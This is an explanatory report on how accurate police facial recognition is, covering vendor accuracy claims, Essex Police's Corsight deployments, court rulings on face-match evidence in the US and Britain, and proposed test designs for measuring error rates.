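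Clearview later answered the complaint that no independent laboratory had tested it by entering NIST's tests in 2021. It ranked near the top for one-to-one comparison and, a month later, for searches. These were much better tests than the one with politicians. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, later cited an accuracy of 99.85% for picking the right face out of 12 million photographs. That rate covers only searches for people who were in NIST's gallery of mugshots, whereas Clearview's customers search billions of pictures from the internet.

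### The case against IntelliVision

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make misleading claims. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision Technologies, a California company, of having no evidence for its claims that its face recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and zero gender or racial bias.

NIST's results undermined these claims, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it claimed. The Record, a news site, reports that the company made "variants" of those pictures for further training. A network learns less about how faces differ from a million altered pictures of 100,000 people than from pictures of a million people.

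IntelliVision agreed to settle, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's order forbids the company to misrepresent its software's accuracy or its performance across different groups. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024) reports that the company may claim a lack of bias only if it has "competent and reliable testing". The FTC made the 20-year order final in mid-January 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025).

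The order binds only one company. No test of limited size could prove "zero bias", but a vendor could honestly say that it had found no difference larger than a stated size at a stated threshold.

### Essex Police and one error in 383,356

Essex Police began regular live deployments in August 2024, using software from the Israeli company Corsight. Early in 2025 the force published results for 38 deployments. The system had made 383,356 match attempts and raised 61 alerts, one of which was wrong. Biometric Update gave the overall accuracy as 99.9997%, and Corsight presented this as proof that its technology was dependable.

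One wrong alert in 61 is a good result. But the 99.9997% figure counts everyone who didn't trigger an alert as a success, including any wanted people the system failed to recognise, so a system that never raised an alert would score 100%.

The force already had a hint that the software was missing people. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), by the superintendent who authorises the deployments, describes how the force investigated the wrong alert, which happened in Southend in October 2024. Staff replayed the day's footage at a threshold of 40 instead of the usual 55, and the software flagged four more people who looked like people on the watchlist. Staff thought they were the same people but couldn't be sure. The live system had raised four correct alerts that day, so if the four extra matches were also right, it had missed at least half of the people on the watchlist who passed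 the cameras.

### The claims in the equality assessment

British police must consider how a new technology could affect different groups. Big Brother Watch obtained an earlier version of Essex Police's assessment for facial recognition. In May 2025, Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* traced three of the assessment's claims to their sources.

Essex Police had promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above", at which it said false positives would be equally common in all groups. That number came from Mansfield's test of NEC's software, which Essex doesn't use. Jennings now accepts that each threshold applies only to the software it was set for.

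The assessment also gave Corsight's algorithm a "bias differential" of 0.0006, which the supplier called the lowest of any that NIST had tested. Computer Weekly found nothing on NIST's website to support this. Jennings has since explained the calculation. It starts from the false match rates (FMR) of Corsight_003, an algorithm NIST tested in 2022:

- white men 0.0010
- Black men 0.0007
- white women 0.0005
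- Black women 0.0011

The highest and lowest rates do differ by 0.0006, but these are rates for one-to-one comparisons at a very lenient threshold. Essex's watchlists hold about 2,000 people on average, so an FMR of 0.0010 would produce about two false matches for every passer-by, too many for any force to use that setting on a street.

Subtracting the rates also hides large relative differences when both rates are small. Suppose another algorithm wrongly matched one pair in a million in one group and 100 in a million in another. Its "bias differential" would be about 0.0001, which looks much fairer than Corsight's 0.0006, although it would wrongly match pairs in one group 100 times as often as in the other.

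NIST instead publishes the ratio of false matches between the groups with the most and the fewest. Corsight's algorithm had a ratio of 113 and ranked 22nd, while the best algorithm, from Idemia, had a ratio of 5. Corsight's ratio doesn't measure bias on the streets of Essex either, because it also comes from one-to-one comparisons.

The third claim was that a 2022 test by the US Department of Homeland Security had shown Corsight's ability to "perform equally across all demographics". The software identified over 99.3% of people in every skin-tone group. But the test measured bias only in correct identifications, so it couldn't show whether strangers in one group were more likely to set off false alerts. When Corsight advertised itself as "#1" in the test, the department said it didn't know what the claim referred to.

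Corsight called Computer Weekly's facts "partial, manipulated and misleading" but didn't say which ones. Essex Police replied that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing, and that it had recorded only one false positive among 1.7 million faces. The force didn't explain why it had relied on a test of another company's software. In January 2025 it had admitted doing no "formal or detailed" testing of its own, though it had run a two-day acceptance test with police officers in July 2024.

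Like Essex, Kent Police (2026) relied on the American results. Its assessment the following January still listed them as evidence "provided by supplier".

### Three false alerts in nine days

The system raised three more false alerts between 18 and 26 August 2025, and Essex Police stopped using it. By then it had scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments, with 350 positive alerts and four false ones. About 1% of alerts were wrong, which is still a low rate.

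On its website, Essex Police blames poor-quality pictures for all four errors. This explanation fits the first two, which involved a thumbnail and a file of only 1.9 kilobytes, but it fits the others less well. Jennings describes the third picture as "of reasonable quality", and the person stopped looked very similar. The fourth was a large file, but it showed a missing child from the side.

That last false match scored 75.46, far above the threshold of 55. A threshold high enough to prevent it would probably have made the force miss a great many wanted people. Essex and Corsight instead raised the minimum face size for both the watchlist and the live video. This should exclude thumbnails, but not a large picture taken from a bad angle.

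The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the data protection regulator, the ICO, published its audit, *Essex Police* (2026). The ICO wrote that the force had identified "potential accuracy and bias risks". Accounts differ on why the force paused. Jennings links the pause to the false alerts, while Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) attributes it to a study by Cambridge University. A later report that the force had paused for the audit can't be right, because the audit was in November, after the cameras had stopped. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* quotes the force as saying it acted because of "potential bias".

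Big Brother Watch (2026) said its warnings had come true only after 2.5 million people had their faces scanned. That figure is a count of faces scanned, so it may include the same person more than once.

### Half of wanted people, or nine in ten?

In the Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past Essex Police vans in Chelmsford in February 2025. At the threshold of 55, the system identified only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Out of every 100 people in each group, it recognised about ten more Black people than white people, and it was also more likely to recognise men than women.

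Four of the six people misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. Wilding and Booth quote the Cambridge report's description of this as "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Jennings, summarising the same study, reports no disparity in incorrect identifications. The two accounts may differ because the six errors include some at lower thresholds, but six errors are too few to establish whether there was a disparity.

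In the other test, reported in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory ran Corsight's software on Mansfield's 2022 footage of about 4,000 passes by volunteers. The laboratory used a watchlist of about 180,000 faces, much larger than any police force's, so that the test would produce enough errors to count.

| Match threshold | Listed people found (TPIR) | False alerts | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR predicted for a list of 1,800 |
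|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 5.02% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 2.67% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 0.83% | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 0.33% | Under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | Under 1 in 100,000 |

At Essex's setting, the software found 89% of listed people instead of 51%. It recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, the same pattern as in Cambridge, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

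The gap between 51% and 89% is too large for chance to explain. The laboratory replayed footage from other forces' cameras, so it tested Corsight's algorithm but not Essex's cameras or how the force had set them up. It also used watchlist photographs taken on the same day as the footage. Its results ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the place and day alone. The Cambridge result is more relevant to how many wanted people Essex's vans would miss.

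ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record sensible advice from the committee that reviews Essex's data projects. It told the force not to ignore either result, and suggested bringing the two teams together to find out why they differed. The force's public explanation says both studies showed that the algorithm "performs at a high level", but leaves out the 50.7%. Corsight has also changed the algorithm since the Cambridge study, so that result may not describe the version now in use.

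The laboratory calculated the false alert rate of 1 in 57,000 from seven false alerts in 4,000 passes, assuming that a list 100 times shorter would produce 100 times fewer. It made too few passes to observe such a low rate directly. The assumption is a reasonable approximation, but all seven alerts came from three people, and the true rate could plausibly be two and a half times as high.

Two of those three people were Black, one was Asian and none was white. The laboratory called the software equitable at 55 because the difference wasn't significant, but noted that this setting produced too few false alerts to reveal a difference. At 50, which produced more errors, the difference was significant. Essex Police nevertheless describes 55 as a setting with "no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes".

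The laboratory's watchlist also consisted of custody photographs, mostly good ones. No false alert in its test scored above 61, even though its watchlist was about 90 times as long as Essex's. The false match in August 2025, which scored 75.46, shows that one bad watchlist picture can cause an error that such a test wouldn't predict.

### Back in use

Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026 and kept the threshold at 55, on the advice of the police's chief scientific adviser. That summer, Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reported a company announcement that 22 deployments had scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false positives.

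Officers intervened after 143 of the alerts. The other 30 apparently count as correct because nobody established that they were wrong. Even if officers properly confirmed all 143, the true share of wrong alerts could plausibly be as high as 2%. The force's website also lists one "incorrect intervention" at a deployment with no incorrect alerts, without explaining how that happened.

The same website contains two errors that make the system look worse than it is. It gives the chance of a false alert as "less than 0.2%" and equates this with one in 57,000, but 0.2% is one in 500 and comes from the test with 180,000 faces. It also gives the number of faces scanned before the pause as "more than 108,000" instead of 2.59 million. With four false alerts, the lower number would mean one error in 27,000 faces, while the force's records show a rate of about one in 650,000.

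### Five common faults

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong task | Essex Police supported its use of watchlist searches with Corsight's 0.0006, which came from one-to-one comparisons. |
| Wrong version | FaceFirst advertised a result from 2006, and Essex took a threshold from a test of NEC's software. |
| Unstated threshold | "28 members of Congress" means little without the 80% setting, and FaceFirst's 95% came with no setting at all. |
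| No ground truth | Essex counted alerts as correct even when officers hadn't stopped the person to check. |
| Absence of reported errors taken as absence of errors | The 99.9997% figure treated wanted people who passed unnoticed as successes. |

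## How courts treat face matches and accuracy evidence

American judges have to screen scientific evidence before a jury hears it, which could expose an exaggerated accuracy figure. Most face matches never go through that screening, because the prosecution treats the match as a lead and leaves it out of the trial. The prosecution relies instead on other evidence, such as a witness who picked the defendant from a lineup or a gun that police found in his home.

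Garvie wrote in her 2023 NACDL article that treating face matches as leads had largely shielded facial recognition from the courts for over 20 years. Accuracy still comes up when a defendant asks how the police found him or challenges a search warrant, or when someone sues over a wrongful arrest.

### The tests for scientific evidence

US courts use two main tests. Under the older one, from *Frye v. United States* (1923), the judge asks whether the relevant scientists generally accept the method. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which governs federal courts and which most states follow in some form, general acceptance is only one factor. The judge also considers

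- whether anyone has tested the method, or could test it,
- whether other scientists have reviewed it,
- its known or potential error rate, and
- whether any standards control how people use it.

A court can consider the error rate of the facial recognition algorithm or that of the whole process that produced the match. A prosecutor could offer NIST's results, which show very low error rates for leading algorithms on good photographs. The defence could reply that an officer chose this match from a ranked list, and that nobody knows the error rate of that process. In PCAST's terms, the process lacks foundational validity. *Daubert* sets no maximum error rate, so the ruling may depend on which error rate the judge considers. The same problem arises under *Frye*, because scientists may accept the algorithm without accepting how police use it.

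A Minnesota court tested a face match. In May 2020, a man carried a television out of a clinic in Saint Paul during the unrest after the murder of George Floyd. An analyst ran a still from the security video through FaceVACS software, which returned 20 booking photographs. She ruled out several people, compared the rest by eye and passed on Gerald Archambault's name. She didn't keep the search results.

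In a September 2024 order attached to the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the judge excluded the match, finding that neither the software nor "the process employed here" reliably produced accurate results. Minnesota uses a version of *Frye* that also requires the method to have a reliable foundation. The prosecution still continued because an independent tip had named Archambault.

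Rege, an expert witness at the hearing, takes a different view of the technology, arguing in *Why Facial Recognition Deserves a Role in Criminal Investigations* that it has matured beyond the experimental phase and should be an investigative tool, though not a "smoking gun". The outcome for Archambault was similar, since he still had to answer the charge, but without the match as evidence against him. The ruling is weak evidence about facial recognition in general because it doesn't bind other courts and partly concerns one analyst's method.

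Neither test applies unless somebody offers the match as evidence. The federal judiciary's draft Rule 707, which it released for comment in August 2025 and which isn't in force, would have the same limit. It would apply *Daubert*-style requirements to a machine's output only when a party offers that output in court without an expert.

Fingerprints are a useful comparison because prosecutors do show them to juries. In June 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled on a man's conviction for two restaurant burglaries in Rabner (2026), *State v. French G. Lee*. It ordered a hearing on whether the fingerprint evidence met the state's admissibility standard but didn't overturn the conviction, according to Mealey's *Hearing On Admissibility Of Fingerprint Evidence Ordered By N.J. Supreme Court* (2026). Prosecutors may therefore have to justify using a method that courts have accepted for decades, but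 may not have to justify a face search that produced the only suspect.

### What the defence can see

A defendant can't challenge a facial recognition search without knowing about it. The ACLU's brief cites a 2024 investigation by the Washington Post, which obtained records of more than 1,000 cases from police departments in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Garvie suggests that defence lawyers should ask about facial recognition in every case where identity is disputed and a picture of the suspect exists.

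The leading case on what information defendants should get about a face match is the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and hit an employee with a pistol. Detectives sent a still to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. The detectives instead sent all the footage to the New York police, where an analyst chose a different still and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop workers then picked him from separate sets of six photographs. Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024).

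His lawyers asked for 13 items, including the source code, the false match and false non-match rates, and whether those rates came from tests or from real use. The prosecution supplied two of them, the matched photograph and the top candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused the rest. She reasoned that the New York police were a separate body, that the software had merely supplied a photograph resembling the robber, and that the witnesses' identifications were the basis for the arrest. Since the prosecution wouldn't mention the software at trial, she also saw no reason to hold a hearing on its reliability.

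The appeal court reversed her decision in June 2023 and ordered the prosecution to produce the other 11 items. It gave several reasons:

1. The New York police had run the search for the prosecution, so they were part of its team.
2. If the software picked the wrong man, the witnesses never had a chance to pick the robber. Its reliability therefore affects how much their identifications are worth.
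3. Other faces on the candidate list might point to another suspect.
4. The technology was novel and no New Jersey court had found it reliable, so nobody could say in advance whether the material would help the defence.

But the court let the jury hear the identifications. In judging a photo lineup, courts mainly consider whether the police pressured the witness or made the suspect stand out, and this court held that the reason for including someone is irrelevant. This seems a weakness in the test, since a lineup that follows a face search can mislead an honest witness even when the police run it perfectly. The defence can explain this to the jury, but the jury has to weigh that explanation against a confident witness's testimony.

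Three years later, New Jersey's Supreme Court narrowed *Arteaga*. Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court in *State v. Tybear Miles* that the earlier decision hadn't created a checklist for every case.

Miles is charged with a 2021 murder in Jersey City, though nobody has identified him as the gunman. An informant watched footage recorded two blocks away, called one of the men in it "Fat Daddy" and gave the police his Instagram name. His profile picture was then used in facial recognition searches. One search ranked Miles eighth of ten, behind other people, while another returned pictures of him in all of the top five places. The New Jersey State Police had no record of a request, so it isn't clear who ran the searches.

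The prosecution argued that the software was only an investigatory tool. The State of New Jersey's *Appellant's Brief in Support of Motion* said the informant's information would have "inevitably" led officers to the same witnesses without the software. The state's police chiefs also said the search had played a minimal role (NJSACOP, 2025). The argument is stronger here than in Arteaga's case, because Miles's sister and former girlfriend know him and recognised him in video stills. But the defence disputes that the police would have reached them anyway, and the court thought Miles was entitled to examine how the police found them.

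The two decisions treat the main items like this:

| Item | *Arteaga*, 2023 | *Miles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version of the software | Ordered | Ordered |
| Error rates and NIST results | Ordered | Ordered, including published documents |
| Original and edited probe images | Ordered | Ordered |
| Candidates and scores | Already supplied | Partly supplied |
| Details of the database and the analyst | Ordered | Ordered |
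| Source code | Ordered | Only if the defence shows a particular need |

EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) describes the ruling as requiring disclosure of any use in a criminal case. The court was a little more cautious, saying such basic information would be the minimum for a fair trial "in most cases".

The loss of the source code probably matters less than it sounds. Miles's own lawyer told the court he didn't know whether the code would help. A modern algorithm's behaviour depends largely on what it learned in training, and reading the code wouldn't show how often it mistakes one person for another in blurred pictures. Running the same software on suitable test images would be more useful.

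Published error rates may not help much either, because they usually come from tests with better pictures and stricter settings than police use. Michael King, the biometrics researcher who searched a mugshot collection for his own face, told the court that police often relax the controls that support accurate results. For instance, they may set a low threshold to fill the candidate list.

Since October 2024, Maryland law (*Md. Code, Crim. Proc. § 2-504*, 2024) has required prosecutors to disclose whether police used facial recognition, which systems and databases they searched, and all results that led to further investigation. Under this law, a defendant like Arteaga would learn that a search had happened. But the law doesn't mention error rates, and a prosecutor might read it as excluding candidates whom the police ignored.

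In August 2025, Maryland's appeal court reversed Craig Johnson's robbery conviction because the prosecution hadn't disclosed its use of facial recognition fully and in time, as Berman (2025) explains in *Criminal Conviction Reversed After State Failed to Timely & Fully Disclose*. The opinion, written by Judge Nazarian (2025), is unreported, so it isn't binding precedent. It concerns Johnson's right to test the match and doesn't establish that the match was wrong.

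### Warrants and arrests

Police need probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds based on facts, to arrest someone or search a home. A judge deciding whether to approve a warrant usually hears only from the police, so the decision depends heavily on how the officer describes the match.

In February 2024, a street camera in Cleveland, Ohio, filmed a man shooting another man in the back. Detectives saw the gunman go towards a block of flats at 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, they watched a man leave the same area and visit a shop. His build, hairstyle, clothes and walk were similar to the gunman's. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview AI and replied that the man was probably Qeyeon Tolbert.

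The detective's warrant application said that police had "received an identification" through the "Fusion center", and that the man was on parole to Apartment 1 at that address. It didn't mention facial recognition or the report's disclaimer, which called the results investigative leads and barred their use in any court filing. According to the ACLU's brief, the search had returned at least eight candidate photographs. Police found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment.

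A trial judge suppressed the evidence in January 2025, saying that the information was "admittedly unreliable". The appeal court reversed that order in September. Judge Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, explained that the trial judge had skipped the necessary questions:

1. Did the detective make a false statement on purpose, or with reckless disregard for the truth? Leaving out a fact can count.
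2. If so, would the application still show probable cause without that statement?
3. Did the detective present an important inference of his own as a fact?

The appeal court sent the case back for answers without ruling on the software's accuracy. The trial court suppressed the evidence again, and the prosecution appealed again. That appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026).

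Part of the dispute is whether police had grounds for the search without Tolbert's name. The prosecution says they did, because police had seen the suspect use a door that opens directly into Apartment 1. The ACLU replies that the warrant application never said where the door led, and that only the "identification" linked the suspect to that apartment rather than another in the building. The prosecution may be right that the detective had enough evidence for a warrant, but in that case he could have called the match a lead, explained where the door opened and let the judge decide.

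In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's wrongful-arrest lawsuit against a detective in the city of Florence. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police arrested Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he hadn't been at the bank. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, for now, to give the detective immunity.

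The ruling came before Osorio had to prove his account. It also leaves open how much corroboration is enough, which is the harder question in cases like Robert Williams's, where police added a lineup. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), facial recognition doesn't by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. Florence's police had a similar rule, according to Osorio's complaint. A court can make such a rule more effective, because an officer who ignores it may have to pay damages.

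### Two challenges in Britain

The main British cases concern police policy for live cameras, and neither court had to decide whether a match proved somebody's guilt.

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after it used facial recognition cameras near him while he was shopping and at a protest. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had breached its equality duty by never checking, either itself or through an independent test, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias.

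The court didn't find that the software was biased. The force had figures on its alerts, but it couldn't compare error rates between groups because it had deleted the data on everyone who passed without triggering an alert. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court accepted that this was understandable but said it didn't relieve the force of its duty. Having an officer check each alert didn't relieve the force of that duty either, because people make mistakes too.

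This is probably the most useful court decision so far on accuracy evidence, because it makes the police responsible for checking for bias before anyone proves harm. But it doesn't specify a test or an acceptable error rate. Essex Police later cited a threshold from a test of another company's software, so a force can produce an assessment without learning much about its own system.

Shaun Thompson, the anti-knife-crime campaigner, brought the second challenge with Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch. Officers had stopped Thompson in London in 2024. The system had mistaken him for his brother, who was on the watchlist, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. On 21 April 2026, the High Court upheld the force's policy in *Thompson and Carlo v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*.

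Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy still left officers too much choice about when, where and against whom to use the cameras. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports that the court disagreed and found that the policy complied with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. CMS notes that Thompson and Carlo hadn't claimed that live facial recognition was inherently unlawful. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the court as saying that race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted".

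The court found the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy lawful, but it did not test the force's error rates. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, thinks the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported on the day of the judgment that the decision was set to be appealed.

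### How much weight a match deserves

If a court did hear about a match, an expert could state its weight as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of a score this high if the pictures show the same person / chance of a score this high if they show different people

Suppose the right person would certainly score this high, and so would one stranger in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is then 10,000. Like any other new evidence, the match multiplies the odds that existed before it, in this case by 10,000. Concluding that the odds are 10,000 to 1 that the police have the right person is a common mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy.

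If a million people are equally plausible suspects, the odds against any one of them being the offender are about a million to 1. About 100 innocent people among the million would score as high as the offender, so the odds against a suspect who matches are still about 100 to 1, and that suspect is probably innocent.

A prosecutor would reply that no real case starts with a million equally plausible people. The offender had to be near the shop that evening, for example, and may have known when the owner emptied the till. The match becomes much stronger evidence as other facts narrow the pool of possible suspects.

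| Equally plausible people | Odds that the match is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The reply is correct if the other evidence is independent of the search. When a witness picks someone from a lineup because of the same resemblance, the pick narrows the pool much less than it seems to. Even narrowing the pool by the offender's sex, race and age can mislead, because many algorithms give higher scores to strangers who share those traits. If the police narrow the pool to 1,000 similar men, perhaps one in 1,000 of them would score this high instead of one in 10,000, which would make the odds even, not 10 to 1.

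The Cleveland case shows what good independent evidence might look like. Police had linked the suspect to 403 East 152nd Street before they ran the search. If the software then named a man who lived there, coincidence would be a poor explanation, because a look-alike from Clearview's billions of photographs could live almost anywhere. This assumes that nobody picked Tolbert from the candidates because of his address, and that the address was right. Tolbert argued that a state police database didn't list the flat as his parole address. Even if both assumptions hold, the evidence would show only that he was the man in the shop, and the police would still need to prove that this man was the gunman.

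An expert can rarely calculate the likelihood ratio for a police match, because converting a similarity score into a likelihood ratio requires scores from many pairs of pictures already known to show the same person or different people. Those scores must come from the same software and from pictures with about the same blur, lighting and angle as the one in the case. With a poor still, one stranger in 50 might score as high as the suspect. The ratio would then be at most 50, and even if only 100 people could plausibly be the person in the still, the match would be more likely wrong than right.

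## Test designs and data that would give trustworthy error rates

If somebody had tested police searches on realistic pictures of people whose identity was certain, a court could weigh a face match properly and a detective could judge how much checking it needs. In 2023, Garvie knew of no such test of the whole process. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) list what the National Physical Laboratory's tests of police software leave out. They want evaluators to use real police pictures of varying quality, check whether operators understand thresholds and scores, and measure how much the software's answer influences later decisions. The laboratory says its Corsight test didn't cover the operators' role.

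### A test of retrospective search

A police force and an independent laboratory could build a much better test out of solved cases.

1. They write down the claim before they start. "Our system is 99% accurate" is too vague for any result to refute. A testable claim would be that when operators search the custody database with a CCTV still of someone who isn't in it, they name an innocent person less than 1% of the time. The testers also decide in advance how many searches to run and what counts as an error.

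2. They take the probe images from real casework. Ideally they draw them at random from everything detectives submitted over a year, including pictures the operators thought too poor to search.

3. They establish who is in each picture without using the face match. A conviction isn't enough, because the case may have started with the match. An arrest at the scene minutes after the camera filmed the offender is much better. A fingerprint on the shop door is weaker, since it shows that a man was there at some point but not that he is the man in the still.

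4. They search for each person twice. The first search uses the full gallery. For the second, they remove every picture of that person from a copy of the gallery, including any under another name, which makes it a target-absent search. A different operator reviews each search, so nobody sees the same still twice.

5. They use the gallery, software version, threshold and list length that the force uses every day.

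6. They score what the software returns and, separately, what the operator decides. If the offender was in the gallery and the operator named somebody else, they record both a miss and a wrong name.

The main weakness of this design is that solved cases probably have better pictures than unsolved ones. Testers can partly correct for this by weighting the results to match the mix of pictures that detectives submit. Suppose operators name the wrong person in 8% of searches with very small faces and 1% of searches with clear ones. If a fifth of the test pictures show very small faces, the overall error rate is 2.4%. If half of the pictures detectives submit do, the force should quote the weighted rate of 4.5%.

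### Hiding known cases in normal work

People tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested. Blind insertion avoids this by hiding test cases in the ordinary workload. A small team outside the search unit prepares a still of a known person, gives it a crime reference and has a detective submit it like any other request. The operator runs the search, writes the usual report and learns only later that it was a test. The team has to intercept the report, or officers might go to an innocent person's home.

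A laboratory test can show how well operators compare faces. Blind insertion would also show how they perform when they have 30 other requests waiting, or when the case file describes a horrible crime and a candidate has a record for something similar. The team could submit the same still with two different case files to see whether the case details change the operator's answer. It could also enter a wrong name as the first operator's decision and count how often the second reviewer notices the error.

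That last experiment would be particularly useful. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, whom Oswald and colleagues quote, found that when officers disagreed about a live match, they usually confirmed it. Nobody knows how often reviewers of retrospective searches do the same.

Forces could manage the number of tests needed if they worked together. New York's specialist unit runs about 26,000 analyses a year, so making one in 50 a test would give about 520 results. British forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and making 1% of them tests would give about 2,900 results.

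Blind insertion is much harder to use on the investigation that follows, because a realistic test would involve questioning real people. Auditors would instead have to follow a random sample of matches from real cases and find out what happened to everyone the operators named.

### Counting the people live cameras miss

Officers can check a live camera system's alerts for false matches, but the system produces no alert when it misses someone on the watchlist. To count misses, a force can put volunteers on the watchlist, have them walk past the cameras during a normal deployment and log every pass. Essex Police did roughly this with actors, and its system identified only about half of those on the list.

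Small details of such a test can make the system look more accurate than it would be in ordinary use. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers could walk and chat normally, but the testers asked them not to look down at a phone as they walked towards the camera. The resulting 89% is therefore little guide to how well the system recognises wanted people who do. A fairer test would not tell volunteers how to behave, and would use older watchlist photographs of the kind police really have. If the officers on duty don't know who the volunteers are, the test can also measure how often they find the right person in the crowd after a correct alert.

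Measuring how often a system misses people takes fairly few volunteers. If the true detection rate is 90%, a test with 100 volunteers will usually give an estimate within six percentage points of it, and a test with 400 will usually come within three.

False alerts are far too rare to measure this way. Confirming the laboratory's predicted rate of one in 57,000 would take about 171,000 passes without an error. But ordinary deployments already involve millions of passes, nearly all by people who aren't on the list. A force can therefore get a good false alert rate from its own deployments if officers properly check every alert.

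Comparing error rates between demographic groups also requires data on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlist. Observers could note the apparent sex, age and ethnicity of passers-by during randomly chosen minutes, without storing any faces. Watchlist data should be easier to collect, but Essex Police doesn't routinely collect the list's demographic make-up, on the grounds that it fills the list from crime data and intelligence.

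### How many searches are enough

The formula for n independent tests without an error, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, has a handy shortcut for finding the highest plausible error rate p (the upper 95% limit). Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

National police guidance suggests that a live system should wrongly flag fewer than one person in 1,000. To show that a retrospective search meets the same standard, with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 target-absent searches without an error for each demographic group. Testing men and women separately in three ethnic groups therefore requires about 18,000 searches.

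A single error doesn't ruin the test, but it makes it longer.

| Errors seen | Searches needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

Even a good system can easily fail the shortest version of the test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted level, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 searches without an error. To give that system an 80% chance of passing, testers would have to plan for nearly 20,000 searches and allow up to 12 errors.

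All of this assumes independent searches, and ten pictures of the same woman aren't independent. If she happens to look like someone in the gallery, she may cause ten errors, and if she doesn't, she may cause none. A common correction is

effective number of searches = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where m is the number of searches per person and r runs from 0, if one result for a person reveals nothing about the next, to 1, if all results for a person are the same. Take 300 people with ten pictures each, which makes 3,000 searches. If r is 0.3, they are worth about 810 independent searches, and a perfect score shows only that the rate is below 0.37%. If r is 1, they are worth 300, and the limit is 1%.

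The Corsight test gives a rough idea of r. Its 401 volunteers made 3,988 passes, but the published standard error for false alerts is about twice what independent passes would give. The passes were therefore worth roughly 1,000 independent ones, which implies an r of about 0.3. (Only three people caused the false alerts, so this is a very imprecise estimate.)

Testers should therefore try hardest to increase the number of different people. The volunteers included 60 Black women. Even if none had set off a false alert, as many as 5% of Black women might still do so over a similar number of passes.

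Oswald and colleagues would also replace the laboratory's significance tests with Bayesian analysis. An analyst might then conclude that one group's error rate is probably between one and six times another's, instead of declaring the difference significant or not. This would stop police from reading "not significant" as "equal". But it can't make up for having too few volunteers, and with so few errors the result would depend noticeably on what the analyst assumed beforehand.

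### Cheaper substitutes

Computer-generated faces, such as those in Cuellar and colleagues' experiment, raise few privacy problems, and testers know for certain which images show the same person. Testers can also change only the lighting or the skin tone, so they can tell what caused an error. But how much two generated strangers look alike depends on the program that made them, so a false match rate measured on such faces may not hold for real people. Generated faces are useful for finding weaknesses in an algorithm, but much less useful for estimating how often a police search goes wrong.

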